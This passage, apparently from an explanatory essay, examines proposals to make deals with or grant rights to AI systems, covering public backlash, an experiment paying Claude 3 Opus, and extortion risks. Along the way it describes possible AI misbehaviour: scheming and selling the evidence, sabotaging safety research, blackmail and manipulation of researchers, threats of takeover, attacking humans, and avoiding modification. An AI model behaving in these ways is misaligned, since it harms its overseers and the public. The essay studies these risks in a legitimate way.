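Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make duties enforceable, because a fine can deter a system that owns property but not one that already expects to be deleted. They would bar AI systems from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly ties rights to a system's capacity to keep promises and take responsibility, and relies on AI systems' commitments to report on themselves. Both approaches would protect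 people more than rights alone, but a fine deters only a system that has enough wealth to care about losing it, and that wealth is itself a danger.

### Public backlash

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes bargaining with AI as far outside mainstream opinion. Voters who object when foreign mining companies sue their government are unlikely to object less when an AI does. A commenter on *A taxonomy of barriers* argues that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for a country or for humanity, and expects governments to take "an extremely grim view" of any that try. *A taxonomy of barriers* itself would welcome governments as the human side of the bargain. That would give the deals more legitimacy, but the AI would then be dealing with a party that can change the law.

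A badly designed deal could deserve the backlash. Transformer gives the example of a developer that pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, where a system might learn to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Salib told Transformer that a system that reveals its bad intentions invites the developer to modify it or keep it out of use, so even an honored deal could leave it worse off.

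There is little evidence yet of what paying an AI achieves. In an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, Claude 3 Opus accepted the deals they offered more than 75 percent of the time. They made the $4,000 in donations they had promised, but the money changed its behavior no more than a chance to raise its objections with Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. If a hearing works as well as a payment, developers could offer hearings first, which would be cheaper and easier to defend in public.

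### Leverage over people

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges that mechanisms for making promises believable can also make threats believable. Commenters on Nardo's proposal worry about blackmail, and about prominent researchers who feel obliged to an AI system that is good at manipulating people. One commenter fears that individual researchers will start negotiating on their own.

Some proposed bargains come close to extortion. Redwood Research suggests that a developer might pay an AI system to find security flaws, to stop sabotaging safety research, or not to try to take over the company. A tribunal could enforce payment for finding flaws like any other fee, but if it enforced payment for ending sabotage, other systems would learn that sabotage earns money. It should enforce deals for work and information, but not promises that a party obtained by threatening harm.

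That rule would not stop an AI system from growing powerful through honest trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system could use its earnings to become strong enough to attack humans with little loss to itself. They think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because in their model such a system would have attacked earlier without rights. Anyone who doubts that prediction has much less reason to accept the risk.

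Developers could limit the danger of paying AI systems by delaying payment, as Redwood Research's escrow would, and Nardo would keep large resources from AI systems until humanity is much safer. But the AI party's best protection against broken promises is early payment that nobody can take back. Nardo would be happy to give $100 to a charity at Claude's request now. Payments that small would pose little danger and would build a record of kept promises, but they would not persuade an AI system to do $10 million worth of work in advance.
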